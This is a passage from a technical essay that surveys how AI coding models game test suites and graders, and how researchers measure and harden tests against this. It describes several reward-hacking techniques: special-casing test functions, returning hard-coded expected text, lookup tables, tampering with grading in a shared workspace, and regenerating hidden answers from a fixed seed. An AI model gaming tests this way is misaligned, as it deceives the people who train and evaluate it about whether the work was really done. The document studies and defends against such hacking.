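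A lookup table can pass any suite that leaves an input untested, so a perfect attacker who could read the tests would succeed on almost every task. A success rate below 100% means special-casing some tasks was too difficult for this attacker within its budget, and a stronger attacker may manage it.

### An attack on 49 SWE-bench tasks

Rajan attacked the first 50 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, except one whose reference patch did not pass in the test set-up. The remaining 49 all come from two of the benchmark's twelve projects, the astronomy library Astropy and the web framework Django.

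For each task, the attacker received the issue, the tests that a fix must turn from failing to passing, and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, labeled as the fix to avoid. It proposed up to three patches and rated its confidence in each. Rajan ran the patches rated at least 7 out of 10 through the benchmark's grader, and counted a task as hackable if the grader accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference.

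Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, hacked 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%). With the same prompt, its successor Claude Sonnet 5.5 hacked 28, 29 and 28 tasks in three runs, an average of 57.8%. Without the excerpt from the reference patch in the prompt, Sonnet 5.5 averaged 32.0%. The table also includes a looser count (any patch passes) and a stricter one (the patch gives a different result on an input stated in the issue).

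| Attacker | Any patch passes | A passing patch behaves differently from the reference | The difference appears on an input the issue states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 28.6% | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5, mean of three runs | 65.3% | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5 without the reference excerpt, mean of three runs | 49.0% | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Some of the accepted patches simply special-cased the tests. One checked whether either of two test functions was calling the code and applied the new behaviour only then. Another returned the exact text that the test expected, whatever data it received.

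The three runs of Sonnet 5.5 gave nearly the same rate, but all three attacked the same 49 tasks. Even if those tasks had been chosen at random, a rate of 57% would have a 95% interval of about 43% to 70%. The benchmark's other ten projects could have much stronger or weaker tests.

### When the exploit is the correct fix

A passing patch may be correct even if its author was trying to cheat, so Rajan checked every passing patch in two stages. The first stage compared the patch's changed lines with the reference's, ignoring spacing and comments. For patches that differed, another model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marked which of those inputs the issue stated. Rajan ran the script twice on the reference, dropped any input whose result differed between runs, and ran the script on each patch.

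Sonnet 4's attack produced 25 passing patches across 14 tasks. Five matched the reference fix almost word for word, and two more gave the same results as the reference on every input. Three of the 14 tasks had no other passing patch, so excluding these seven patches lowered the rate from 28.6% to 22.4%.

The check matters more when the attacker can't see the reference. Without the excerpt, 28 of Sonnet 5.5's 91 passing patches were the reference fix, compared with 6 of 141 with the excerpt. Counting every task with a passing patch as hackable would have given 49.0% instead of 32.0%. Rajan's explanation is that when a bug is small, the shortest patch that passes is the fix. The model may also remember fixes from its training data, since the tasks are public.

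Reading the code is not a reliable substitute for running it. An attacker on the leap-year task might submit

```python
def is_leap(y):
    return y % 4 == 0 and (y % 25 != 0 or y % 16 == 0)
```

Running this program shows that it is correct, although someone who knows the calendar rule would probably think it was wrong and just happened to pass. It combines the equivalent mutant that replaces 100 with 25 and a similar one that replaces 400 with 16.

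### When a different patch may still be valid

The execution check can also err in the other direction, because a patch can behave differently from the reference and still solve the task. The leap-year reference returns True for the year 0. If the task doesn't mention the year 0, a program that raises an error for that year is a reasonable alternative, while a program that returns True for 1800 breaks the leap-year rule.

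*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this with three nested sets of behaviour. The smallest is what the tests check, the next is what the task description requires, and the largest is everything the reference does. A passing program is wrong only if it departs from something that the description requires and the tests don't check. Differences from the reference outside the description are free choices, which can be common and hard to judge. In PatchDiff, an earlier study that *TestJack* cites, reviewers could confirm only 28.6% of the patches that diverged from the reference as wrong and could not decide about most of the others.

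To address this objection, the last column of Rajan's table counts only differences on inputs that the issue states. The rates fall to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5, which are probably too low. One Sonnet 4 patch hard-coded a name and a piece of text from the test, which is clearly a hack, but the stricter count excludes it because its results differed only on inputs that the issue doesn't mention.

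Rajan also read the 18 patches from Sonnet 4 that behaved differently and judged 11 of them, on 8 tasks, to be real hacks. That gives a rate of 16.3%, between the other two rates. The remaining seven were borderline. One handled an empty list, as the issue asked, but not the other kinds of empty collection that the reference covers. Nobody read the 179 differing patches from Sonnet 5.5, so the rate for the stronger attacker probably lies between 21.8% and 57.8%.

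### The same tests and three attackers

The attack rate more than doubled from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 5.5 on the same tests. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) also show that the attack rate depends on the attacker, using models from three companies. They told each model to earn the reward without doing the task, and gave it three attempts at each of 102 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work.

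| Attacker | Attempts that succeeded | Tasks with at least one success | Attempts that succeeded when the attacker could read the grading code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 37.3% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 43.5% | 68.6% | 82.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% | 87.3% | 99.3% |

One could correctly report the result of these experiments as either 23% or 99%. Reading the grading code helped Gemini far more than it helped Opus, which had already found most of the gaps without it.

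A policy in training usually can't read the tests, but it gets thousands of scored attempts and may end up stronger than the model that attacked the tests beforehand. A trainer can allow for this by choosing an attacker at least as capable as the policy is likely to become and letting that attacker see the tests. The attacker's success rate will probably overestimate how often the policy games the tests early in training, before it has learned to look for gaps.

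The result also depends on what the attacker can access. In the Terminal-Bench experiment, the attacker and the grader shared a workspace, so some attacks could tamper with the grading instead of exploiting a gap in the checks. When Zeng and colleagues moved the grading into a separate sandbox with the same checks, the share of Opus 5's attempts that succeeded fell from 69.9% to 30.1%.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, attacked weaknesses in the whole evaluation set-up. They reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, without solving any tasks. If an attacker can take over the set-up in this way, the attack rate would be near 100% however thorough the tests are. The rate therefore reflects the strength of the tests only if the rules of the attack forbid tampering.

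### What a failed attack rules out

A successful attack proves that the tests have a gap, once someone has confirmed that the program is wrong. Failed attacks are much weaker evidence that the tests have no gap. Three independent failures are compatible with a success chance of up to 63% per attempt, by the same 95% bound as for mutants that all fail the tests.

The attack rate is a lower bound on the share of tasks with exploitable tests, and repeated runs raise it. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, report a task on which 49 attempts missed a flaw that an attacker with access to the grading code found twice. Finding the flaw did not strictly require the code, so a luckier or more capable attacker could have found it without reading it. In Rajan's audit, Sonnet 5.5 hacked 28 or 29 tasks in each of three runs, but 35 different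 tasks overall. Each run therefore missed at least six tasks that were hacked in another.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a failure should reassure the person who ran the test. Kaur writes about attempts to draw harmful output from a model, but the arithmetic carries over. Let q₁ be the chance that the attack succeeds if the tests are loose, and q₀ the chance that it appears to succeed if they are sound. A failure multiplies the odds that the tests are loose by

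(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

With a perfect check against the reference, q₀ is 0, because only wrong programs count as successes. Say the trainer starts out thinking that a task's tests are as likely to be loose as sound. If an attacker that beats 80% of loose suites fails, the probability that the tests are loose drops from 50% to 17%. If the attacker beats only 20% of loose suites, its failure lowers the probability to 44%, which is hardly worth the computing time.

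Without the check, an attacker's success can be weak evidence that a suite is loose. Suppose an attacker beats 80% of loose suites and gets a correct fix past 50% of sound ones. If the trainer counts both as successes, the formula shows that a success multiplies the odds of looseness by only 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. This factor is the ratio of q₁ to q₀, and a published attack rate gives neither value. A trainer could estimate q₁ by deleting tests from suites that look sound and counting how often the attacker exploits the missing tests.

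### Mutating answers instead of programs

Rajan compared an attacker with a form of mutation on the Terminal-Bench-Science tasks. Their graders check scientific results, such as fitted parameters or reconstructed maps, and accept answers within some tolerance.

The attacker was Sonnet 5.5, working as an agent for up to an hour on each task. Its instructions were to work out how the grader probably behaves, build a stand-in for it, and try at least three kinds of attack, without reading the tests or tampering with the grading. It failed on all 61 tasks that finished.

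The other method used no language model. Rajan took the reference's output files and damaged them in known ways, such as by scaling the numbers, adding noise, shuffling rows or cutting the file short, then ran the 780 damaged outputs through the real graders of 40 tasks. On 35 tasks, the grader accepted nothing clearly wrong beyond its stated precision. Four graders accepted outputs with larger errors, including a map with every value 34% too high. The remaining grader checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full reward to a file that was missing other required numbers.

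The attacker had tried four of these five tasks and failed on each. In a separate test with at most two attempts per task, an attacker that could read the grading code beat one of 67 tasks, which was not among these five. It did so by regenerating the grader's hidden answer from a fixed random seed.

The two methods found different gaps because mutating the answers tests how close to correct a result has to be, while attacking tests whether someone can earn the reward without doing the work. Suppose a grader asks how many leap years there are in 400 years and accepts any answer within 5% of 97. Raising the correct answer by 3% reveals the gap. An attacker trying to avoid the calculation has no reason to think of 100, but the plain rule `y % 4 == 0` gives 100, so the grader would reward an honest mistake.

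### Attacks on a repaired benchmark

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark that OpenAI had estimated to be about 30% broken. They fixed or removed 480 of its 731 tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the problems that automated audits had flagged. The new version has 642 tasks.

Rajan then attacked 100 of the tasks with Sonnet 5.5, once with only the information an ordinary agent has and once with the tests as well. This time a patch counted as a hack only if it failed an additional test that the reference passed. The attacker hacked 23 tasks. One patch for a function that rewrites search queries was a table of the 16 queries in the tests, and another implemented a security option by rejecting only the two arguments used in the tests. For 35 more tasks, some patch passed but the checks could not determine whether it was correct,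 so the attacker could have hacked anywhere from 23 to 58 of the 100.

The repair mostly targeted the opposite error. The most common defects were faults in the grading set-up and tests that required something the task description never mentioned, and both make correct programs fail. The engineers checked each rewritten description by having a colleague solve the task from the text alone, which shows that a correct solution can pass. Dan and colleagues also confirmed that an empty patch fails every task, but an empty patch is the easiest wrong program to reject. The engineers looked for insufficient tests but did not write new ones, so they discarded 33 tasks with this defect and repaired only one.

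With the same procedure, Sonnet 5.5 hacked 9 of 112 tasks in DeepSWE, whose tasks and tests were written from scratch, and 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1.

### Attack rates and the programs that ordinary runs submit

If loose tests inflate scores, ordinary models should pass hackable tasks more often than other tasks of the same difficulty. Rajan found that the pass rate of 134 public submissions to SWE-bench was 28.6 percentage points higher on the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 hacked in its first run.

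Most of that gap is explained by how easy the tasks are, a confounder here much as suite size was in the studies of mutation score. An attacker can hack a task only if it can get some patch past the tests, and tasks on which that is easy tend to be easy for honest models too. Flagging the 32 tasks on which Sonnet 5.5 got any patch through, right or wrong, produced almost the same gap, 27.1 points. When flags were assigned at random among the tasks the attacker could pass, they matched the hackable tasks' gap 9% of the time. Pooling all three runs reduced this to 1.4%, and Rajan calls the effect real but modest.

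Yao and colleagues examined 4,487 ordinary runs by frontier models that had passed one of five benchmarks. For each run, a model listed the requirements in the task description and wrote tests for any that the submission seemed to violate. They kept a test only if the reference solution passed it, and a second model then checked that the description called for the tested behaviour. They rejected 1,545 of the runs, or 34.4%.

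Their figures rank the two benchmarks in the opposite order from the attacks. Sonnet 5.5 hacked more than half of the sampled tasks on SWE-bench Verified, but they rejected only 7.6% of passing runs there. It hacked 8% on DeepSWE, where they rejected 43.5%. The attacks on the two benchmarks followed different rules, so the comparison is rough, but the reversal is too large to ignore. DeepSWE's tasks are long and have many requirements, and an honest model can easily overlook one that the tests don't check. SWE-bench issues are often small enough that an honest attempt either fixes the bug or fails the tests, even though a cheat could pass them.

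The rejection rate also depends heavily on the procedure. Yao and colleagues tried a shortcut in which they reused a test written for one submission on all the others for the same task. On the three benchmarks where they ran both procedures, the full audit rejected 43% of passing runs and the shortcut rejected 64%. The full audit rejected only about half of the runs that the shortcut rejected. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions.

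SWE-ABS writes extra tests in advance to cover unexecuted code and to reject mutants of the reference. On the same three benchmarks, its tests caught 9.9% of the runs that the full audit had rejected. If the audit's verdicts are broadly right, the mutants represented few of the mistakes that strong models made on these tasks.

### What two audits need to share

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that what an attack success rate measures depends on the definition of success, the attacker's goals, the conditions of the attack, and how the researcher combines repeated attempts. Two rates are comparable only if these match and success is judged accurately. The paper is about attempts to make chatbots produce harmful content, but published audits of test suites have the same problem.

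| Audit | Attacker and budget | What the attacker saw | How the researchers confirmed a hack | Tasks hacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajan, SWE-bench Verified | Sonnet 5.5, up to three patches | Issue, failing tests, part of the reference | Different result from the reference | 57.8% |
| Rajan, SWE-bench Pro V2 | Sonnet 5.5, two attempts | Task only, then also the tests | Fails a new test that the reference passes | 23% |
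| Zhong and colleagues, five terminal benchmarks | Three models, pooled | Task only | Verdict of a language model | 16% |
| Zeng and colleagues, Terminal-Bench | Opus 5, three attempts | Task only | Verdict of a language model | 87.3% |

No two rows differ in only one respect. For example, the attacker saw less and the definition of a hack was stricter in the second row than in the first, so the drop from 57.8% to 23% doesn't show that SWE-bench Pro V2 has stronger tests.

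Even identical attacks can produce different rates. Zhong and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both describe an audit in which the same three models passed 4,848 times and a language model judged 3,632 of those passes to be hacks. Zhong and colleagues report 13 hackable tasks out of 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0, while Zeng and colleagues report 47. Both groups removed duplicates of tasks shared between benchmarks, apparently by different rules.

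A report of an attack rate that others could compare with their own would need to state:

- how the researchers chose the tasks, which ones they excluded, and how they counted duplicates
- the attacker's exact model and tools, and whether it saw the tests, the grading code or the reference
- the number of attempts per task, with the success rate per attempt as well as per task, and the spread over repeated runs
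- whether the attacker could tamper with the grading
- how they established that a passing program was wrong, with separate counts for differences on stated inputs, differences elsewhere and undecided cases

Researchers should also keep the attacker's programs, since others may later want to apply a stricter rule. Rajan also attacked 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection for training coding agents, and got a usable result on 16, but saved only excerpts of the attacker's files. Without the full programs to run against the reference, the audit could establish only that between 2 and 4 of the 16 tasks were hackable.

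## Random and hidden tests: bounds that do not depend on who wrote the program

A mutation score depends on the choice of operators, and an attack rate depends on the attacker. Random testing, an older method, gives a guarantee that holds no matter who wrote the program. The tester draws random inputs from those the program has to handle and uses the results to bound how often the program can be wrong.

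Suppose a program gives the wrong answer on a share e of the inputs. A random test misses the error with probability 1 − e, so the program passes n independent tests with probability

(1 − e)^n.

The earlier bound for surviving mutants uses the same formula, with mutants in place of inputs. The only property of the program that affects its chance of passing is its error rate e, so an honest mistake and a deliberate cheat with the same e are equally likely to pass. The table applies the formula to three incorrect leap-year programs, with test years drawn from 1601 to 2000.

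| Program returns | Years wrong, of 400 | Chance of passing 10 random years | Chance of passing 20 | Tests needed to bring the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `y in (1996, 2000)` | 95 | 6.6% | 0.4% | 12 |
| `y % 4 == 0` | 3 | 93% | 86% | 398 |
| `y % 4 == 0 and y != 1900` | 2 | 95% | 90% | 598 |

Random years are very good at catching the lookup, which passes the four hand-picked tests, but poor at catching the plain rule `y % 4 == 0`, which the hand-picked test on 1900 always catches. The 598 tests in the last row exceed the 400 available years because random draws repeat. A tester who never draws the same year twice needs 311, and could also run all 400.

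### Random tests against planned ones

Most testing methods divide the inputs into groups that should behave alike and take at least one test from each, as MC/DC does with its four groups of years. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) describes a 1984 comparison of this partition testing with random testing by Duran and Ntafos, who simulated programs whose inputs fell into 25 or 50 groups. In each group, the program had a 2% chance of failing on nearly all inputs, and otherwise failed on fewer than 5%. One test per group found an error only slightly more often than the same number of random tests, and 32 random tests did as well as 25 partition tests.

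Hamlet and Taylor varied the assumptions of this model, and random testing stayed at least 80% as effective as partition testing. Partition testing gained a clear advantage only when testers already knew where failures were likely and sampled more heavily there.

A tester can sample century years more heavily by drawing five random years, with replacement, from each of the four leap-year groups, again 20 tests in all. The group of century years that are not leap years contains only 1700, 1800 and 1900, and the patched rule with `y != 1900` is wrong on the first two. It passes all five draws from that group with probability (1/3)^5, or 0.4%, compared with 90% for 20 years drawn from the whole range. The lookup almost never passes the 20 tests.

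Hamlet and Taylor warn against treating passing planned tests as evidence of reliability. A tester needs about 4.6 million random tests without a failure to be 99% confident that a program fails less than once in a million uses. Passing one test from each of 100 groups of inputs gives high confidence only that the program fails less than about once in 25 uses.

### Programs written after the tests

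The formula (1 − e)^n applies only if the author had no information about the tests. Suppose a tester draws 20 random years and keeps them as a fixed suite. The lookup `y in (1996, 2000)` will almost certainly fail. But about five of the 20 years will be leap years, and a lookup that lists exactly those years will pass, although it is wrong on about 92 of the 400 years. There are so many possible lookups that one of them passes whichever years are drawn, even though any particular wrong program is unlikely to pass.

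Rewards give a policy information about the tests even when the tests are hidden, so after some training the policy's programs are no longer independent of the suite.

A stronger bound covers all programs of limited length at once. If every program fits into b bits, there are at most 2^b of them. Each one that is wrong on more than a share e of the inputs passes with probability at most (1 − e)^n, which is no larger than exp(−en). The chance that any of them passes is therefore at most 2^b × exp(−en). Setting this to a small probability d and solving for n gives

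n ≥ (b ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / e.

Ngo (2011), in *Sample complexity for finite hypothesis classes*, proves the bound this way and credits it to Valiant's 1984 work on learning theory.

At 8 bits per character, 400 bits hold 50 characters, and the leap-year rule takes 45. With b = 400, e = 1% and d = 5%, the tester needs about 28,000 random tests to be 95% confident that every program of up to 50 characters that is wrong on more than 1% of inputs will fail at least one. This guarantee holds even if the policy reads the tests or trains on them for months. For one program fixed in advance, about 300 tests give the same assurance.

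The bound limits lookup tables because they are long. Among 28,000 years drawn at random from 1 to a billion, about 6,800 are leap years, and listing them at 30 bits each takes about 200,000 bits. *Occam's Razor*, a chapter of Kearns and Vazirani's textbook on learning theory, points out that a program can always fit its examples by storing them in a table, but that nobody should expect it to predict anything else.

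The bound does not depend on the number of possible inputs. The same 28,000 tests would be enough for Dijkstra's multiplier, with its 2^54 pairs of inputs, if the programs fit into 400 bits. For a domain of only 400 years the bound is useless, because 400 bits can store a right or wrong answer for every year, and testing every year takes only 400 tests.

### Shorter descriptions and one-bit feedback

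Real programs are much longer than 50 characters, and the number of tests needed grows in proportion to b. However, the derivation only counts programs, so any list of 2^400 programs, long or short, gets the same bound if someone fixes the list before drawing the tests. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) disputes the common idea that such results prove that simpler rules are better.

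A trainer can use this freedom to give plausible programs short descriptions. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, measure a machine-learning model's description length by how much one would have to tell an expert who fell asleep when the test data was created. For code, the policy before training could serve as the expert. A program it writes with probability p would count as log₂(1/p) bits long. A program it writes once in a million attempts would then need about 1,700 tests at the same e and d, however many characters it has. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, suggest a similar refinement for short prompts but leave open how to construct suitable probabilities.

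Limiting the feedback also limits how closely a program can fit the tests. Suppose a search makes up to T attempts at a task, learns only whether each one passed, and stops at the first pass. Every result before that is "fail", so the results can't guide later attempts, and the search can end in at most T different programs. The tests then have to rule out T programs instead of 2^b, and b ln 2 in the formula becomes ln T.

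| Programs covered, at e = 1% and d = 5% | Random tests needed |
|---|---|
| One program, fixed in advance | 300 |
| First program to pass within 1,000 attempts, with pass/fail feedback only | 990 |
| First program to pass within a million attempts, with pass/fail feedback only | 1,700 |
| All programs of up to 50 characters | 28,000 |
| All programs of up to 1,000 characters | 555,000 |

Training continues after a program first passes, and each later pass/fail result adds to the number of programs the search could reach. An error message that prints the failing input and its expected output reveals far more, because the next program can store both.

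Bertran and colleagues tested limited feedback on Claude agents that built machine-learning models for eight datasets. Agents that learned only whether each model beat their previous best did at least as well as agents that saw the full score. The researchers also gave agents the validation data used to compute the score and told them to maximize the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data. Fresh agents, given only a short prompt describing the strategy, could reproduce the honest gains but not the inflated ones. A lookup table's success can't be reproduced this way either, because it depends on details that don't fit into a short description.

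### Inputs, expected answers and rare errors

All these bounds measure errors on the distribution that the tests come from. With years drawn from 1601 to 2000, the table of all 97 leap years in that range has e = 0, even though it makes errors on later years. Some agents looked for this kind of gap in *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), where they had to make programs run faster. They studied how the checker exercised the program and rewrote the code to suit those inputs. Among the runs the researchers read, this was most common with agents based on GPT-5.5, and one based on Kimi K2.6 independently found the same shortcut as a GPT agent. The researchers add that it is hard to say when such specialization becomes illegitimate, since fitting code to its expected workload is also normal engineering.

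The expected answers must also be right. Hamlet and Taylor considered large-scale random testing impractical without a mechanical way to judge the results. Trainers can usually judge them against a reference solution, but any errors in it make a correct program more likely to be rejected as the number of tests grows. If the reference is wrong on a share v of the inputs, a correct program agrees with it on n random tests with probability (1 − v)^n. With v = 0.1%, a correct program fails a suite of 598 tests 45% of the time and a suite of 28,000 tests practically always.

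*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports that adding generated tests, which were not purely random, cut the average share of incorrect solutions that passed from 8.27% to 2.11% across 257 problems. On 134 of those problems, the stricter suite also rejected more of the solutions that had counted as correct. Some of those solutions may have been wrong all along, but some of the new tests were too strict, and the problems they belonged to were later removed.

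A program with a low error rate can still contain a serious error, because e counts every input equally. The login patch in Rajan's audit, which dropped the check for an encrypted connection, would pass any number of random tests that used encrypted connections. Hamlet and Taylor accept that random testing is unsuitable for such errors, because catastrophic failures can be so infrequent that only tests aimed at them will find them before users do.

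An agent can earn its reward with a correct program and still skip the work the trainer intended. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a task in which an agent had to recover a mathematical transformation from a voice memo. The checker tested the agent's program on random vectors, which rules out a lookup table. But the task's files included the reference solution, so the agent copied the three constants from it, which made its program correct on every input, and noted that it hadn't needed the audio.

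### Properties, fresh inputs and renamed tasks

Modern tools make random testing easy. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) defines a property as a statement about a program's behaviour that must hold for every valid input. A property-based test generates many inputs and checks the property on each. Hypothesis, a Python library for property-based testing, draws 100 inputs by default. If the property were agreement with the reference, such a test would almost certainly catch the leap-year lookup.

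A property can also replace the reference, but it may be too weak. Naziri and colleagues give the example of testing whether a sorting function's output is in order. A function that drops elements passes, so the tester also has to check that the output contains the same elements as the input. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) note in *EvilGenie* that the repair tool GenProg once passed such an ordering check by returning an empty list.

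Language models can now write property-based tests for large programs that have no reference solution. Naziri and colleagues ran such a tool on ten programs, including PyTorch, PostgreSQL and the compiler GCC, and filed 180 bug reports. Maintainers had confirmed 65 of the 136 that did not duplicate other people's reports. In an earlier evaluation on Python packages, the tool's developers judged that only 28 of 50 sampled reports described real bugs. False alarms that a developer could ignore would cause a reward to reject correct programs.

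Metamorphic tests, which date from the 1990s, compare a program's answers to related inputs. The Gregorian calendar repeats every 400 years, so a leap-year function should give the same answer for y and y + 400. This check is weak on its own, because a function that always returns False passes it. The relation is more useful for deriving new tests from ones with known answers. Adding 400 to the four test years gives 2396, 2399, 2300 and 2400, with the same expected answers. The lookup fails on 2396, and the patched rule fails on 2300. The mutant with 200 in place of 400 still passes, and no shift by a multiple of 400 will catch it, because its answers also repeat every 400 years.

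If the tester draws new inputs for every attempt, no author can store them in advance, and the bound for one program applies to each submission. Fresh inputs also change what training reinforces. In the earlier model of selection, each round doubles the weight of every passing program. A fixed suite of 20 random years has a 90% chance of accepting the patched rule, and if it does, the patched rule keeps its weight relative to the correct rule in every round. With 20 fresh years each round, the patched rule sometimes fails and loses on average about 5% of its relative weight per round, which leaves 38% after 20 rounds. The lookup loses half of its relative weight every round.

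*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) applied the same idea to logic puzzles by changing names. The model saw descriptions of trains, some labelled eastbound, and had to state a rule such as "trains with a red car go east". Some answers just listed the eastbound trains by name, and a checker that applied each answer to the given trains accepted them. The researchers then renamed the trains and cars and checked the same answers again. Real rules still worked, but lists of names failed.

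Models from the GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, which were trained with checkable rewards, produced such lists, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral never did. GPT-5-mini gave none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. To test whether the reward was responsible, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of one model. With the ordinary checker, a gap between the reward and the score on renamed puzzles opened midway through training and kept growing, while with the renaming checker it stayed near zero. The experiment covers only one type of puzzle, but it is direct evidence that a transformed test can remove the incentive to produce such lists as well as detect them.

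The technique depends on finding a change that defeats the shortcut. *Unmasking shortcut solutions of coding agents on partial differential equations* (2026) found that, under the original prompt, about one in ten passing programs returned the target solution without solving the equation. It recommends rerunning accepted programs, unchanged, on variants of the task whose solutions are not just rescaled copies of the original solution.

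### Why hidden tests added little in EvilGenie

Trainers and benchmark designers often set aside some tests and run them only at the end. Gabor and colleagues measured how well this detects cheating. They gave 154 hard programming-contest problems to three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They hid a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and let the agents read and edit the rest.

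Of the 462 programs, 14 passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven were hacks, such as hard-coded answers, three were shortcuts that worked only on some inputs, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Five of the seven hacks came from the nine problems whose tests rejected some valid answers. Three more shortcuts, all by Claude Code, passed the hidden tests too. A language model that read the code was highly effective at finding clear cases of cheating, and the hidden tests improved on it only minimally.

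One reason is that the hidden tests came from the same list as the visible ones, so a shortcut that fits most of the list fits both parts, however the researchers split it. One of Claude Code's programs solved the smallest inputs by brute force and printed 0 for all the others, assuming that most large test cases had the answer 0. Ten is also a small number of tests. A program that is wrong on 5% of the inputs passes ten random tests 60% of the time, and passing all ten shows with 95% confidence only that e is below 26%.

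There was also little cheating for the hidden tests to catch. On the 145 problems with sound tests, hard-coding and tampering together accounted for about 2% of Claude Code's programs and under 1% of each other agent's. Most of Claude Code's shortcuts had already failed the visible tests. Gabor and colleagues checked only a sample of the programs that none of their methods had flagged, so they may have missed some cheating. They also expect detection to be harder in large codebases than in contest problems.

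Gabor and colleagues count the four honest failures as false alarms because they were looking for cheating. *Countdown-Code* (2026) likewise warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of reward hacking. A trainer measuring the wrong-accept rate should still count those failures.

Hidden tests reveal more when they differ in kind from the visible ones. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), agents built 30 systems, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combined features that the specification required to work together. For a database, the visible tests covered joining, grouping and filtering separately, while a hidden test might use all three in one query.

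Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden ones was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. One agent's compiler was a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The paper attributes the whole gap to reward hacking, but a gap could also arise when an honest agent builds features that work separately but fail together. Weaker models had larger gaps, which lack of skill explains at least as well as cheating does.

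## Strengthening tests with mutants, and paying models for mutation score

A surviving mutant is a wrong program that passes the tests, so it shows which test is missing. A model can read the mutant and write a test that rejects it. Developers have also trained models to write tests by rewarding them for killing mutants. Both practices produce test suites that reject more wrong programs. But the new tests may also reject correct programs, and a model rewarded for killing mutants may find ways to do so without writing better tests.

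### How SWE-ABS writes stricter tests

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened the tests of all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks in two stages, with GPT-5 doing the writing.

The first stage relies on coverage. The model receives the issue, the reference patch and the developers' tests, and writes a broader set of tests. It then reviews its tests for details that only the reference would satisfy, and loosens them. One task involved a misleading error message about a missing table column. The model's first test required the exact wording of a new message, and the revised test checks only for a few key words and the column names.

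Next, a program analysis finds the lines the patch changed, plus lines in the same function or class that supply values to them or use values from them. A coverage tool reports which of these lines the tests never ran, and the model writes tests to run them.

In the second stage, the model reads the reference patch and its tests, then writes up to two mutants per task, which are wrong patches that still pass the tests. One task required making a file reader case-insensitive, including for "NO", its marker for missing data. The reference patch converts the text to upper case before comparing it. Like the lookup `y in (1996, 2000)`, the mutant hard-codes the tested values. It accepts only "NO" and "no", so it passes the tests but fails on "No".

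Three model votes then decide whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves like the reference. On a sample of 100 mutants, the equivalence verdicts matched human labels 98% of the time. If a wrong mutant passes the tests from the first stage, the model writes a test that the reference passes and the mutant fails. If an equivalent mutant fails, the tests are too strict, and the model loosens them.

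Yu and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents on the public leaderboard, all of which had passed the original tests. Of these, 2,184 (19.8%) failed. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. Strengthening the tests for all 500 tasks cost about $1,250.

They also measured how much each step contributed. A task counts as strengthened if the new tests reject at least one patch that used to pass.

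| Tests added to the originals | Tasks strengthened, of 500 | Average fall in agents' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Initial new tests | 190 | 10.3 points |
| Initial tests and coverage step | 198 | 11.3 points |
| Initial tests, coverage step and mutants | 251 | 14.6 points |

Most of the improvement came from asking a strong model for more tests and showing it the reference. Coverage added only eight tasks, probably because the model's initial tests already ran most of the relevant lines. Mutants raised the count by more than a quarter, but the experiment didn't test an equal extra round of test writing without mutants, so part of that gain may come from the extra round itself.

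A smaller experiment isolates the effect of follow-up rounds better. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, Otterson (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write a test suite for a Python module, froze it, and gave the same model a list of the surviving rule-based mutants. Over five repetitions on each of four modules, the follow-up rounds killed an average of 78% of the survivors (95% interval 59% to 94%). Freezing the first suite matters because first attempts vary so much, with five attempts on one module killing between 50 and 168 mutants.

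Otterson's result shows that a model can kill mutants that someone points out to it, but not that the improved suites reject other wrong programs. The SWE-ABS result is stronger evidence on that point, because the rejected patches came from agents that had no part in making the mutants.

### What the rejected patches got wrong

Yu and colleagues classified 100 of the rejected patches by hand. They labelled 47 as logic errors, 35 as incomplete fixes, 7 as type mismatches, 6 as mishandled boundary cases, 1 as an off-by-one error and 4 as other.

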